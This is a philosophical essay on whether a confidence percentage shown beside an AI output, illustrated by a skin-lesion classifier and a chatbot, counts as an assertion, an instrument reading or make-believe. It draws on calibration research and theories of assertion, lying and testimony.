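# Is an AI confidence score an assertion?

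## The percentage beside an AI answer, and what an assertion is

Many AI systems print a percentage beside their answers. A program that sorts photographs of skin lesions may show "malignant, 85%", and the doctor or patient who reads this will usually use the figure to judge how far to trust the label. The figure is a confidence score, which is a number, usually a percentage, given with an AI output to indicate how likely that output is to be correct.

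It is not obvious whether a confidence score is an assertion or an instrument reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines an assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. A doctor who tells a patient that a growth is probably malignant has made an assertion, and she has lied if she believes the opposite. A thermometer that shows 39 degrees has asserted nothing. Its reading carries information because it varies with the temperature, and nobody vouches for any particular reading. The thermometer may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with it, but it cannot lie. A confidence score is produced by a machine, like the thermometer's reading, but it is presented as a verdict on a particular case, like the doctor's diagnosis. One may hold that the score is only a reading, that the AI system asserts it, or that the company behind the system asserts it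 through the system.

### One lesion, four displays

Suppose a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, labels a photograph of a skin lesion "malignant" with a raw score of 0.85. In the developer's records, only 70% of past lesions with that score were malignant. The developer could show the result in several ways.

- Display A shows the raw score: "malignant, 85%".
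- Display B shows a score corrected to fit the records: "malignant, 70%".
- Display C starts from the corrected 70% and raises it to 85%, because readers rely on the system too little.
- Display D comes from a chatbot, which writes "I am 85% sure it is malignant".

Researchers have studied displays like Display C. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that presenting an AI model as more confident than it is can improve the final judgements of the people it advises.

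A and C look identical on the screen. In A, nobody has changed the number, and it overstates the recorded frequency by 15 points. In C, somebody had the better number and replaced it. Any moral difference between the two must lie in how the number got there, which the reader cannot see.

### Where the numbers come from

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each category, called a logit. Logits can be any size, and their sum is not fixed. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that every category receives a value between 0 and 1 and the values sum to 1. With two categories, if the logit for "malignant" is about 1.73 higher than the other, softmax gives "malignant" a value of 0.85. Softmax does not compare this value with what happened to any patient, even though it looks like a probability. *Is my Driver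 Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022), a paper on systems that recognise what a driver is doing, therefore calls such values "pseudo-probabilities".

Whether the scores deserve to be treated as real probabilities depends on calibration, the match between scores and outcomes. If they are well calibrated, about 70% of the cases scored 70% turn out as predicted. A 2005 study found that neural networks choosing between two categories were typically well calibrated, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the more accurate networks of the following decade were not. The usual remedy is recalibration, which changes the scores so that they match observed frequencies better. In *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*, Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis (2026) recalibrated a classifier of seven kinds of skin lesion. They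 sorted its predictions into 15 bins by score and compared the average score in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. The average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, was 5.18%. Dividing all the logits by a single constant reduced it to 0.91%. Both figures come from one public collection of images, and the scores may not match outcomes as well in a clinic that sees different patients.

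Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, so a single lesion that proves benign does not show that its 70% score was wrong. Good calibration also does not make a score useful. In the collection that Pathirana and colleagues used, 1,627 of the 10,015 images show one of the two malignant conditions, so a program that printed "malignant, 16%" under every image would be almost perfectly calibrated on that collection but useless.

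A confidence score also differs from a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A dermatologist may look at the lesion, read "70%" on the screen and keep a credence of 0.9. A score can appear on a screen without being anyone's credence, so anyone who thinks that the AI system itself asserts the score must either show that the system has a credence or explain how it can assert something without one.

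The number in display D is generated as text. A chatbot runs on a language model, which generates text piece by piece, and it generates "85%" in the same way as the words around it. The model need not contain a value of 0.85 anywhere. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three such models photographs that patients had taken and asked for up to three diagnoses, each with a confidence rating from one to five. When a model rated a diagnosis five out of five, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition in only 47% of cases for the weakest model and 67% for the strongest. The rating for a model's leading diagnosis varied little from case to case. It averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, and its correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence was between 0.05 and 0.18.

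These were cheap and mid-priced models, judged against the opinions of dermatologists who often disagreed with one another, so the figures do not show that every chatbot's ratings are poor. They are still relevant to whether a confidence score is an instrument reading or an assertion. An instrument reading has to vary with what it measures. Higher ratings went with slightly more agreement, but a number that stays near four whether the experts find the case easy or hard is a poor reading. Display D also sounds the most like a person talking.

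### Force and content

The same words can be an assertion in one use and not in another. Philosophers separate the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut", which share a content but differ in force. Assertoric force, a term from the German logician Gottlob Frege, is whatever makes an utterance a claim rather than a question, a guess or a mere display of words. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" but asserts only the whole conditional.

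J. L. Austin built a general theory of speech acts on this distinction. He distinguished uttering meaningful words (the locutionary act), what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting or warning (the illocutionary act), and what she brings about in the hearer, such as conviction or fright (the perlocutionary act). The developer behind display C picks the number to increase reliance, which is a perlocutionary effect. But one can influence people without asserting anything, so this aim does not show that an assertion took place.

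Being true does not give an utterance the force of an assertion either. A technician who tests a microphone in a windowless room by saying "It's raining" asserts nothing, even if the sentence happens to be true. An obsolete label on a bottle still presents its contents as wine or bleach, though nobody now vouches for it. The missing verb in "malignant, 85%" does not prove that it lacks force. Robert Stainton pointed out that a person who looks at a passing car and says "very fast" can make an assertion. So displays A to C may be assertions despite their clipped form, and D may not be one even though it contains a complete sentence.

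It is also unclear whether the number is part of the content. If it is, the display presents a proposition about a probability. Alternatively, the number may work like "probably" in "It is probably malignant", which on one common view weakens the speaker's commitment to the plain proposition that the lesion is malignant. Even if the number is part of the content, its truth depends on what it is a probability of. As a statement about past lesions with the same raw score, "85%" is false and "70%" is true. If the number instead reports somebody's credence, whether it is true depends on whose credence it reports.

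### What assertoric force consists in

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance an assertion. According to one account, which goes back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Liars are a problem for this account because they assert things they don't believe. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish answered that a speaker expresses a belief when she intends her hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think she holds it, which liars also intend. But a suspect who keeps repeating a denial with no hope of convincing anybody still seems to be asserting it. On this account, a confidence score can be an assertion only if someone believes it or intends to appear to believe it.

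Timothy Williamson proposed instead that the knowledge norm sets assertion apart. This is the rule that one should assert only what one knows. An utterance is an assertion because the rule applies to it, so an assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, though a faulty one. The truth norm is less demanding and permits asserting anything true. Williamson drew support from lotteries. Before the result is out, it seems wrong to tell a ticket holder "Your ticket did not win", however long the odds, and a natural explanation is that the speaker does not know it. Critics reply with the case of an owner who says "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken the cat. He breaks both norms, but hardly anyone would blame him. Experiments on such cases first seemed to favour Williamson, but later ones, by Markus Kneer and by Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel, found that most participants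 judged a well-justified falsehood permissible to assert. These experiments concern plain statements, and their results may not carry over to stated probabilities.

According to the commitment account of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, to assert something is to become answerable for its truth and to face penalties if it proves false and one has no good excuse. Robert Brandom's version adds that the asserter must defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and that hearers may rely on it in claims of their own. Such accounts need not require the asserter to believe the claim, but they do require a party who can be held accountable. Peter Pagin objected that answerability is not enough for assertion. A speaker who announces that she hereby commits herself to the truth of a proposition becomes answerable for it, but still seems to have declared a commitment rather than asserted the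 proposition. Defenders of commitment accounts disagree with him about this example.

### Lying, and deceiving without asserting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one believes to be false with the intention that the person addressed believe it. Several philosophers reject the requirement that the speaker intend to be believed. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student knows that the dean knows he cheated, but also that the dean punishes only those who confess. He does not expect to fool anyone, yet he appears to be lying. Roy Sorensen therefore defined lying as asserting what one does not believe, and Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke have defended similar definitions. This report uses "lie" to mean an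 insincere assertion and leaves open whether a lie also requires an intention to deceive.

This matters for display C. The developer may expect distrustful readers to discount the number, so that a displayed 85% leaves them with a credence of about 0.7, which is what the evidence supports. Philosophers call this kind of case an "altruistic lie", in which a speaker tells a distrustful hearer something untrue so that the hearer will believe the truth. It is not a lie on the traditional definition, because the speaker does not want the hearer to believe the untrue statement. It is a lie on Sorensen's definition, provided that the speaker asserts the statement.

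A lie need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, but the man is there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta has lied, although what he said was true. By the same reasoning, display C could still be a lie even if a biopsy confirmed the cancer. A person can also lie through a machine. For example, a customer can lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine.

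Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a statement. Kant described someone who packs a bag as though for a journey in order to catch a thief. The thief draws the wrong conclusion without being told anything. A person can deceive in the same way by wearing a wedding ring or a borrowed police uniform. People can also deceive with true statements. Suppose a developer knows the records and labels display A "model score: 85%". The label describes the model's output correctly, but the developer may still count on patients to take the figure for their chance of having cancer.

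The case against display C therefore depends on whether it is an assertion or a reading. If it is an assertion, and whoever makes it does not believe it, it may be a lie, and the wish to help readers decide well would be a justification or an excuse for lying. Anyone who calls it a lie must also say who lied, whether the AI system or the people who chose the number. If display C is a reading, nobody has lied. A critic could still object that it is inaccurate, but display A is off by the same 15 points. A critic who thinks C is worse than A must then say that someone tampered with the instrument, or used it to deceive, as Kant's householder used the bag.

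## The view that the score is an instrument reading

When a classifier shows "malignant, 85%", as in display A, nobody has examined this particular lesion. The classifier computes the number from a photograph. Nobody decides that 85 is right for this patient, and the developer may never learn that the photograph exists. A different photograph would usually have produced a different number.

A doctor who has seen the developer's records can learn from the score without accepting it. If the score is 85%, but she knows that 70% of past lesions with that score were malignant, she puts the probability at 70%. She is correcting the score as she would correct a bathroom scale that shows two kilograms too much. She could discount an overconfident colleague's estimate in the same way, but he might complain that she had not believed him, and nobody is in a position to make that complaint on behalf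 of the score.

People trust a thermometer because its past readings have been right. Those who call the score an instrument reading argue that people should trust it for the same reason.

### Natural meaning

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". A doctor who says that certain spots mean measles cannot add, without contradicting herself, that the patient does not have measles. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but someone who says so can add without contradiction that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called this non-natural meaning. Here the conductor meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. What the rings mean can also be put in quotation marks, unlike what the spots mean.

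The score gives mixed results on these tests. It resembles the spots because nobody used this 85% to mean that this lesion is probably malignant. But one can quote the score and add that it is wrong, as with the bell.

Grice's positive account of non-natural meaning is more helpful. It requires someone who intends to produce a belief in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Grice compared showing Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X and showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it intended to inform him of something and was not just doodling, so only the drawing has non-natural meaning. A confidence score works like the photograph. A doctor who finds the printout in a corridor, with the patient's name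 on it, learns as much from it as she would have at the screen, and she need not suppose that anyone intended her to believe anything about this lesion.

Another of Grice's examples is harder for the view to explain. He was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red means, non-naturally, that the traffic is to stop, although it would be odd to say that anybody meant this by the change. Traffic lights are automatic, so automatic production alone does not make an output a natural sign. The way the score depends on the image gives the view better support, because a red light does not depend in this way on anything it signals to drivers.

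Unlike spots, "85%" is a conventional symbol that people have to learn to read. An opponent may object on this ground, but "39 °C" is such a symbol too, and it is an instrument reading. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, draw on the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang to describe how thermometers acquired their scales. Water and mercury thermometers gave the same readings at 0 and 100 degrees but different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and nobody had a better thermometer to check them against. Scientists adjusted the instruments until their readings matched as closely as possible, guided by theories about why they differed. They then made the ones they judged best the standard for the next generation. People chose the scale, but the bath determines where on it the mercury stands. Similarly, developers who recalibrate a classifier choose how to mark its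 scale, while the image still determines where the score falls.

Other philosophers have doubted that convention and natural meaning exclude each other. In *Natural Meaning for Natural Language*, David Cole argues that instruments which display information in conventional symbols blur Grice's distinction. Ruth Millikan goes further in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs*, holding that a conventional sign that is true, and has come to be true in the normal way, is also a natural sign. If Millikan is right, the objection fails, but a doctor's true statement that a growth is malignant is also a natural sign of malignancy, and it is still an assertion. Showing that a score is a natural sign would therefore not show that nobody asserts it.

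### How a reading can be wrong

Natural meaning cannot be false: if spots mean measles, the patient has measles. A score can be wrong, so it must also have some other kind of meaning. If display A had only natural meaning, its 85% would mean that the network's output was 0.85 and, so far as the records carry over to new patients, that the lesion belongs to a group of which 70% are malignant. Both are true, so the display would not be in error, yet anyone who knows the records would say that it overstates the danger by 15 points.

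The American philosopher Fred Dretske dealt with this problem by appealing to functions. The pointer of a fuel gauge indicates both how much fuel is in the tank and how much current is flowing through the wire behind it. The instrument is a fuel gauge, not a current gauge, because its function is to indicate fuel. If the wire works loose and the pointer rests on "empty" while the tank is full, the pointer no longer indicates the fuel, but it counts as wrong because it still has the function of doing so.

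According to Millikan, a thing's function is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that led to their being copied. A thing can have a function in this sense even if it often fails to perform it. For example, a sperm's tail has the function of getting it to an egg, even though most sperm never reach one.

Dretske's critics doubt that he can explain how a belief can be false without assuming the kind of meaning he set out to explain. Defenders of the reading view don't need to settle this, because people built the classifier for a purpose and its score can get its function from them, as the fuel gauge gets its function from the car maker.

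Whether display A is wrong then depends on what the score is for. If the developer offers it as an estimate of how often such lesions prove malignant, it is 15 points too high. If the developer offers it only to put the most suspicious lesions at the top of a doctor's list, it is not wrong as long as lesions with higher scores are more often malignant. For an engineer who wants to know what the last layer produced, 85% is correct. A percentage beside the word "malignant" on a patient's phone suggests the first use, even if the manual describes another. The reading view must therefore refer to people's purposes, but these are purposes for the display in general, and nobody needs to have had a purpose concerning this lesion in particular.

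The error in display A is also not a malfunction. Bernard Williams, in a passage that Freiman and Miller quote, imagined a machine that prints out its own state. If something interrupts the route from state to printout, he wrote, the result is a breakdown and not an insincere assertion. In display A nothing has interrupted the route, and every part works as the developer built it. The display is more like a thermometer whose maker painted the degree marks in the wrong places.

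The comparison with thermometers is weakest on what the instrument measures. A bath has a temperature, so two thermometers that show 30 and 50 degrees in the same water cannot both be right. A lesion is either malignant or benign, and a score of 70% is not a property of the lesion alone. Two well-calibrated programs can give the same lesion different scores. One may give it 70%, while a cruder program that gives every image 16% is also calibrated if 16% of the lesions in its records were malignant. A defender can reply that a score measures the image against past cases, and that some programs extract more from the image than others. That seems right, but it means that this lesion has no single correct reading. We can only check how well a program's scores have matched outcomes and how well they have separated malignant from benign lesions.

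### Sources of information and informants

The philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information fits the reading view well. People need true beliefs and often have to get them from others, so they need ways to pick out whom to ask. As MacBain (2004) explains it in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, a good informant on a question believes the truth about it and has some detectable property that goes with being right. The informant is also a "co-operating member of our species" who can see why the inquirer wants to know. A mere source of information lacks this understanding. Craig ties the concept of knowledge to informants, and regards someone who lacks the relevant belief as at most a potential source of information.

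A person can be both a source of information and an informant. A doctor who notices that a patient's skin is yellow uses him as a source of information, and when he tells her where it hurts, he is her informant. Like a good informant, the classifier behind display A has a detectable property that goes with being right, namely its track record. But it doesn't need a belief about the lesion to work, and it has no grasp of what the doctor is trying to decide. Suppose it prints "malignant, 12%" when the doctor is thinking of skipping the biopsy. A colleague who knew this might add that 12% is far too high to skip it, whereas the display would show the same figure whatever she was deciding.

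Critics have doubted whether Craig's account works as a theory of knowledge. MacBain reports the objection that a person may know something and refuse to tell anyone, which seems to separate knowing from informing. The reading view relies only on Craig's distinction, which does not depend on his theory. The distinction is less clear for display D, since a user can tell a chatbot why she is asking and get a different answer.

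### Trusting instruments and trusting people

If the score is an instrument reading, a user seems to need some reason to think the instrument is reliable before believing it. Philosophers disagree about whether hearers need a similar reason before they believe what people tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls those who think hearers do need one reductionists. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe what a speaker says unless they have grounds for doubt, so a traveller in a strange city may believe a passer-by who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. This could matter to a patient who has just installed a skin-checking app and knows nothing about its record. Non-reductionists might allow her to believe "malignant, 85%" at once if it is testimony, but if it is a reading, she may first have to find out how well the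 app performs.

The requirement can be very demanding. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, summarises Keith Lehrer's view that someone who learns from an instrument must accept that it is trustworthy and be able to answer objections. Freiman criticises Lehrer for not saying how much the learner has to know about the instrument's inner workings. This is a serious gap for neural networks, because even their developers often cannot explain why a given image received a given score.

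Ernest Sosa's account is less demanding and covers both instruments and people. A user who repeatedly finds an instrument right gains a basis for relying on it, and from then on she simply assumes it is reliable. Sosa regards language as an instrument too. Stephen Wright's doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), quotes Sosa's argument that a sincere and competent speaker would not easily say something without thinking it. Similarly, a thermometer would not easily show 39 degrees unless the temperature was about 39. On this account, a dermatologist's "70%" and a classifier's "70%" can support a belief in the same way, through the reliability of the dermatologist or the classifier.

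Freiman and Miller object that people say too many false things for testimony to be reliable in general. Sosa could answer that the relevant reliability is that of a particular speaker on a particular subject, and people are more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. Freiman and Miller's objection about instruments is stronger. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, each running at a slightly different rate, and people recalibrate the clocks when they drift too far apart. People therefore have to maintain an instrument's reliability. Somebody has to check a classifier that was reliable on last year's patients, because it may not be reliable on this year's.

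Wright replied to Sosa that we can coherently take some attitudes towards a person's testimony that we cannot take towards an instrument. He argues that speakers, unlike instruments, know things. In his thesis he describes a tourist who asks a bystander the way to a landmark. On one theory, the tourist infers where the landmark is from the fact that the bystander said so, as she might infer a tree's age from its rings. On the theory Wright defends, the tourist can take the bystander's word for it and so come to share the bystander's knowledge. Nobody can take a thermometer's word in this way. A patient may feel betrayed by an app that showed "benign, 98%" for a cancer, but Wright's point is about which attitudes make sense, not which ones people have. If the score is an instrument reading, her sense of betrayal makes sense only if she directs it at the people who built or sold the app.

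Sanford Goldberg also treats speakers and instruments differently, but for another reason. *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (Goldberg 2012) defends the idea that when one person believes another, the process that produces the belief extends into the speaker. Whether the hearer's belief is justified then depends partly on how well the speaker formed her own view. Goldberg denies that the process extends into a clock. Someone who relies on a thermometer has only her own grounds, such as its track record or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer. A colleague's care in forming an opinion therefore helps justify a doctor's belief in it, but a doctor who accepts a score while knowing nothing about the program has a poorly supported belief, even if the program is excellent.

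Freiman and Miller answer that an instrument's makers can be held to standards, just as a speaker can. They report Goldberg's reply that a thermometer's makers vouch for its general reliability, not for the particular reading that a child's temperature is 38.2 degrees. They respond with a story about a constable who wants to know how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman on a balcony, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. Her answer, "I'm fine", comes back along the same chain. They say the paperboy testifies, although he is responsible only for passing the message on correctly.

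The story shows that someone can pass on testimony without vouching for its content. But the wife, who started the chain, did vouch for it. Nobody vouches for a confidence score in this way, because the people who labelled the training images judged other lesions, and no one involved in producing the score has judged this one. In this respect, Goldberg's comparison with thermometers still holds for display A.

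Goldberg later gave the makers a larger role in *Epistemically engineered environments*. He argues that people use instruments within social practices, whose norms require that instruments be interpretable and reliable. Users are entitled to expect makers to follow these norms, and to be told about any innovation that affects how they use the instrument. If a maker fails to meet these expectations, a belief that a user forms from the instrument may be unjustified through no fault of the user. Goldberg discusses the old example of someone who reads the time from a stopped clock. The reader's belief can lose its justification if there is a practice of checking clocks and whoever was responsible for this one neglected it. Without such a practice, the belief may be justified.

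A similar question arises about display A. If patients are entitled to expect that a percentage beside a diagnosis matches outcomes, the developer who knew of the 70% and left the 85% on the screen has undermined their beliefs. If no such practice exists yet, a patient may have been justified in accepting the 85% but was wrong. Goldberg still thinks relying on an instrument differs from relying on a speaker. His later view allows a defender of the reading view to hold developers responsible without calling the score their testimony.

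### Machines that talk

Freiman argues that beliefs gained from conversational AI fit neither the testimony model nor the instrument model. Theories of testimony usually require a speaker who has intentions and whom others can hold to norms and trust, not merely rely on. On the usual view, no machine meets these conditions. Theories of knowledge from instruments don't require a speaker, but they deal with signs such as a green light on a charger. They are mainly about whether the light is reliable and whether the user sees it properly, and much less about the proposition that the battery is full. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a nonhuman source in natural language.

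Display D clearly belongs in this category. A bare percentage probably does not, since Freiman counts a fuel gauge and a display reading "50 degrees" as instruments. "Malignant, 85%" is harder to classify because it contains a word as well as a number, and because Freiman also contrasts the physical causes behind an instrument's indications with the software and data behind a chatbot's answers. A neural network is closer to a chatbot in that respect. But a digital thermometer runs software too, and people don't take it for a speaker. A non-human source and content in natural language define the category, so displays A to C are instruments, or very nearly.

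However, a small change in wording seems enough to move a belief from one category to the other. A developer could replace "malignant, 85%" with the sentence "There is an 85% chance that this lesion is malignant", using a fixed template that fills in the number. The network, the image and the track record would be the same, and so would the reader's grounds for believing the result. But on Freiman's scheme, her belief would change from instrument-based to technology-based. The new category draws attention to what the machine's words mean, but it does not yet explain what would justify a technology-based belief.

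### The norms for instruments

A broken thermometer has done nothing wrong, but Freiman and Miller point out that we expect things of instruments in a way that we do not of the sun or the moon. These expectations apply to the people who design, maintain and use the instrument.

The first norm is accuracy, which requires a thermometer to show a value close to the actual temperature each time. A confidence score cannot meet this norm case by case, but one can require that scores tend to be high for malignant lesions and low for benign ones.

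The second norm is calibration. Calibrating a thermometer means comparing it with a standard and correcting the difference. A confidence score has no such standard, so it must be compared with the outcomes of many past cases, and somebody must repeat the comparison when the program moves to a new clinic. Display A breaks this norm. If the developer has never looked at the records, he has been careless, and if he has looked and left the number alone, he has done something worse. But if the number is only a reading, he has not lied in either case.

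The third norm forbids tampering. What an instrument shows should depend on the thing it measures, not on what somebody would like the reader to believe. Recalibration respects this norm even though it changes the number, because its purpose is to make the scores match outcomes. The norm is harder to apply when makers build in a departure from the measured value. According to Freiman and Miller, car makers design speedometers to show more than the actual speed, for reasons of safety and liability. The same sort of question arises about whether a score like the one in display C is still a reading.

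### Deceiving through a reading

A person can break the third norm to deceive. Suppose the owner of a car winds its odometer back from 180,000 kilometres to 80,000 and parks the car where buyers can look at it. He says nothing about the distance. A buyer reads the odometer, believes it and pays too much. The seller has deceived her, and in many places he has broken the law, but he has not told her anything, and the odometer has not lied to her.

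In a similar example from Grice, someone leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. Neither the handkerchief nor the person who left it means, in the non-natural sense, that the owner is the murderer. Telling works by getting the audience to recognise what the speaker intends, but this plan depends on the detective not recognising it. The odometer trick works the same way. The buyer trusts the number because she thinks only the distance travelled has affected it, and she would stop trusting it if she saw what the seller had done.

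Someone who holds the reading view can therefore condemn anyone who secretly changes a confidence score to mislead patients. A clinic that lowered every score so that fewer patients would ask for a biopsy would be deceiving them, even if nobody at the clinic made a false statement. Similarly, a seller who winds back a car's odometer deceives the buyer, and if he also says "It has done 80,000", he adds a lie to the deception.

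## The view that the AI system itself asserts the score

Chatbots now write as fluently as people, and some philosophers hold that they make assertions. If an AI system asserts its confidence score, the score can be insincere as well as inaccurate, and a patient who feels betrayed by an app that missed a cancer is not simply confused. The view is easiest to accept for display D, in which a chatbot writes "I am 85% sure it is malignant". It is harder to accept for display A, in which a classifier shows "malignant, 85%", and some arguments that support it for D don't support it for A.

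### The same announcement from a person and a computer

Freiman and Miller argue that machines can make assertions. When an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight has changed gates, she seems to assert it. Suppose a computer later makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. They ask why this should not be an assertion too, since the message has the same function, seems the same to the passengers and gives them knowledge in the same way.

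One can build a similar case for display A. Suppose that on Monday a dermatologist studies a photograph and types "malignant, 85%" into the results box of a clinic's software. On Tuesday a classifier fills in the box instead, and another patient reads the same text. If Monday's patient received an assertion, it seems arbitrary to deny that Tuesday's patient did.

However, Monday's patient can ring the dermatologist, who looked at the lesion and can explain what worried her, while Tuesday's patient has no such person to ring. This matters on a commitment account, because an asserter has to answer legitimate challenges. Another weakness of the airport case is that an employee who reads out whatever the airline sends her may not be asserting anything herself. If she only delivers the airline's assertion, the comparison suggests that the computer does too. That would be proxy assertion, and the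 computer itself would have asserted nothing.

Freiman and Miller call what machines produce "quasi-testimony". *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) quotes their definition. Somebody must have designed the machine to produce the output in a way that seems enough like testimony to its audience, and the output must conform to a norm that resembles or depends on a norm of testimony. Freiman and Miller count the date that a camera prints on a photograph, so the definition seems broad enough to include display A. But if the relevant norm is that scores should match outcomes, display A breaks it by 15 points and would not be quasi-testimony, whereas a person's false assertion is still an assertion. Anyone who thinks a score can be a lie also needs a bad score to count as an assertion.

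### What a chatbot can do that a thermometer cannot

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people keep using chatbots partly because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what the answers are for. Second, chatbots appear to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. A falsehood is a fault in an answer but not in a story, which looks like a difference in force. Third, chatbots can defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong, much as we expect of people who make claims.

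These reasons support display D much better than display A. A user can ask the chatbot why it is 85% sure, and it may mention the lesion's border and colour, although these may not have affected the number. The classifier cannot offer its score as a guess on one occasion and a warning on another, and it does not respond to challenges. Only the point about function applies to the classifier, and that point also applies to fuel gauges.

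The nearly constant ratings that Dolphin and Knowles collected make D a poor reading, but D could still be an assertion, since people often assert poorly founded numbers.

Williams and Bayne also collect four objections to chatbot assertion:

- A speaker must understand what she says, and a system trained on text may have no grasp of what the words refer to.
- A speaker must be capable of beliefs and intentions. Ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand assert nothing, because they don't intend to say anything.
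- A speaker must be able to think about other minds, or she could not have the intentions towards her hearer that Grice described.
- A speaker must be subject to the norms of assertion, as a chess player is subject to the rules of chess.

One response is to change the theory of assertion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), suggest that existing theories are modelled too closely on humans and that a more abstract notion of assertion could fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would have to develop the new theory and show that it is better than the old ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither. This demand seems fair, because anyone can define "assertion" so that display A counts, but showing that an insincere "assertion" of this kind was a lie would take a further argument.

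### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-asserters, and compare them with toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only partly understand her words, and her grasp of other minds and of the norms of speech is limited. Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to look for the exact day she starts to assert. The abilities involved develop gradually and at different times, so for a time a child has only some of them, or has them only partially.

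They think the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots, too, have these abilities in part. For example, they cite a study in which Marks and Tegmark looked for patterns of activity inside two language models that varied with whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A state that tracks truth and affects what the model writes is at least somewhat like a belief, though the study does not prove that the models have beliefs.

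Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. They doubt it makes sense to say that someone has promised or asserted something to some degree. They may be right about the acts, since it is hard to imagine a bet that is 60% made. But Williams and Bayne need only say that the capacity to assert comes in degrees, as the capacity to walk does. The more serious difficulty is that we do not know which consequences of assertion carry over to proto-assertion. A toddler can say false things before she can lie. Similarly, a chatbot might be a proto-asserter without being able to lie, if it lacks the settled beliefs that a lie would have to contradict.

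The case for calling the classifier in display A a proto-asserter is very weak. The classifier has no range of speech acts, cannot explain its score and does not understand the word "malignant" beyond sorting images under it. On Williams and Bayne's view, the case would grow stronger as someone added these abilities one at a time, but the classifier would also become more like the chatbot in display D.

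### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that chatbots assert nothing and that people who talk to them are playing make-believe. He draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which props determine what participants should imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Similarly, a chatbot's text can be a prop for imagining that somebody has made a claim, even though nobody intended to make one. On this account, the text is literally meaningless but has a meaning within the make-believe.

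People can learn about the real world from such games. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks chatbots inform people in a similar way, provided the underlying system produces its text reliably.

Mallory's best-known example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he concluded that the program could induce delusions. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death without believing anybody has died. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off.

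Unlike proto-assertion, the make-believe account applies to both displays. Mallory applies it to pocket calculators, and he interprets Sosa's remark that thermometers answer our questions as make-believe too. In the make-believe, the classifier behind display A has answered the question "How likely is this to be malignant?", but in reality neither it nor the chatbot has asserted anything. If a developer raised the score to influence patients, the machine would lie to them only within the make-believe, as Iago lies to Othello only within the play, while the developer would actually be deceiving them.

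Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account leaves no substantial difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Mallory accepts that both are props, and says that better technology only makes the characters more convincing, as it has in computer games. A simpler objection to applying the account to display A is that a doctor who reads "malignant, 85%" doesn't seem to imagine that anybody is talking to her. She has to treat the marks as a word and a number, but people also treat the marks on a ruler as numbers. If that is make-believe, so is nearly all reading of instruments, and the term no longer explains what is special about machines that seem to talk.

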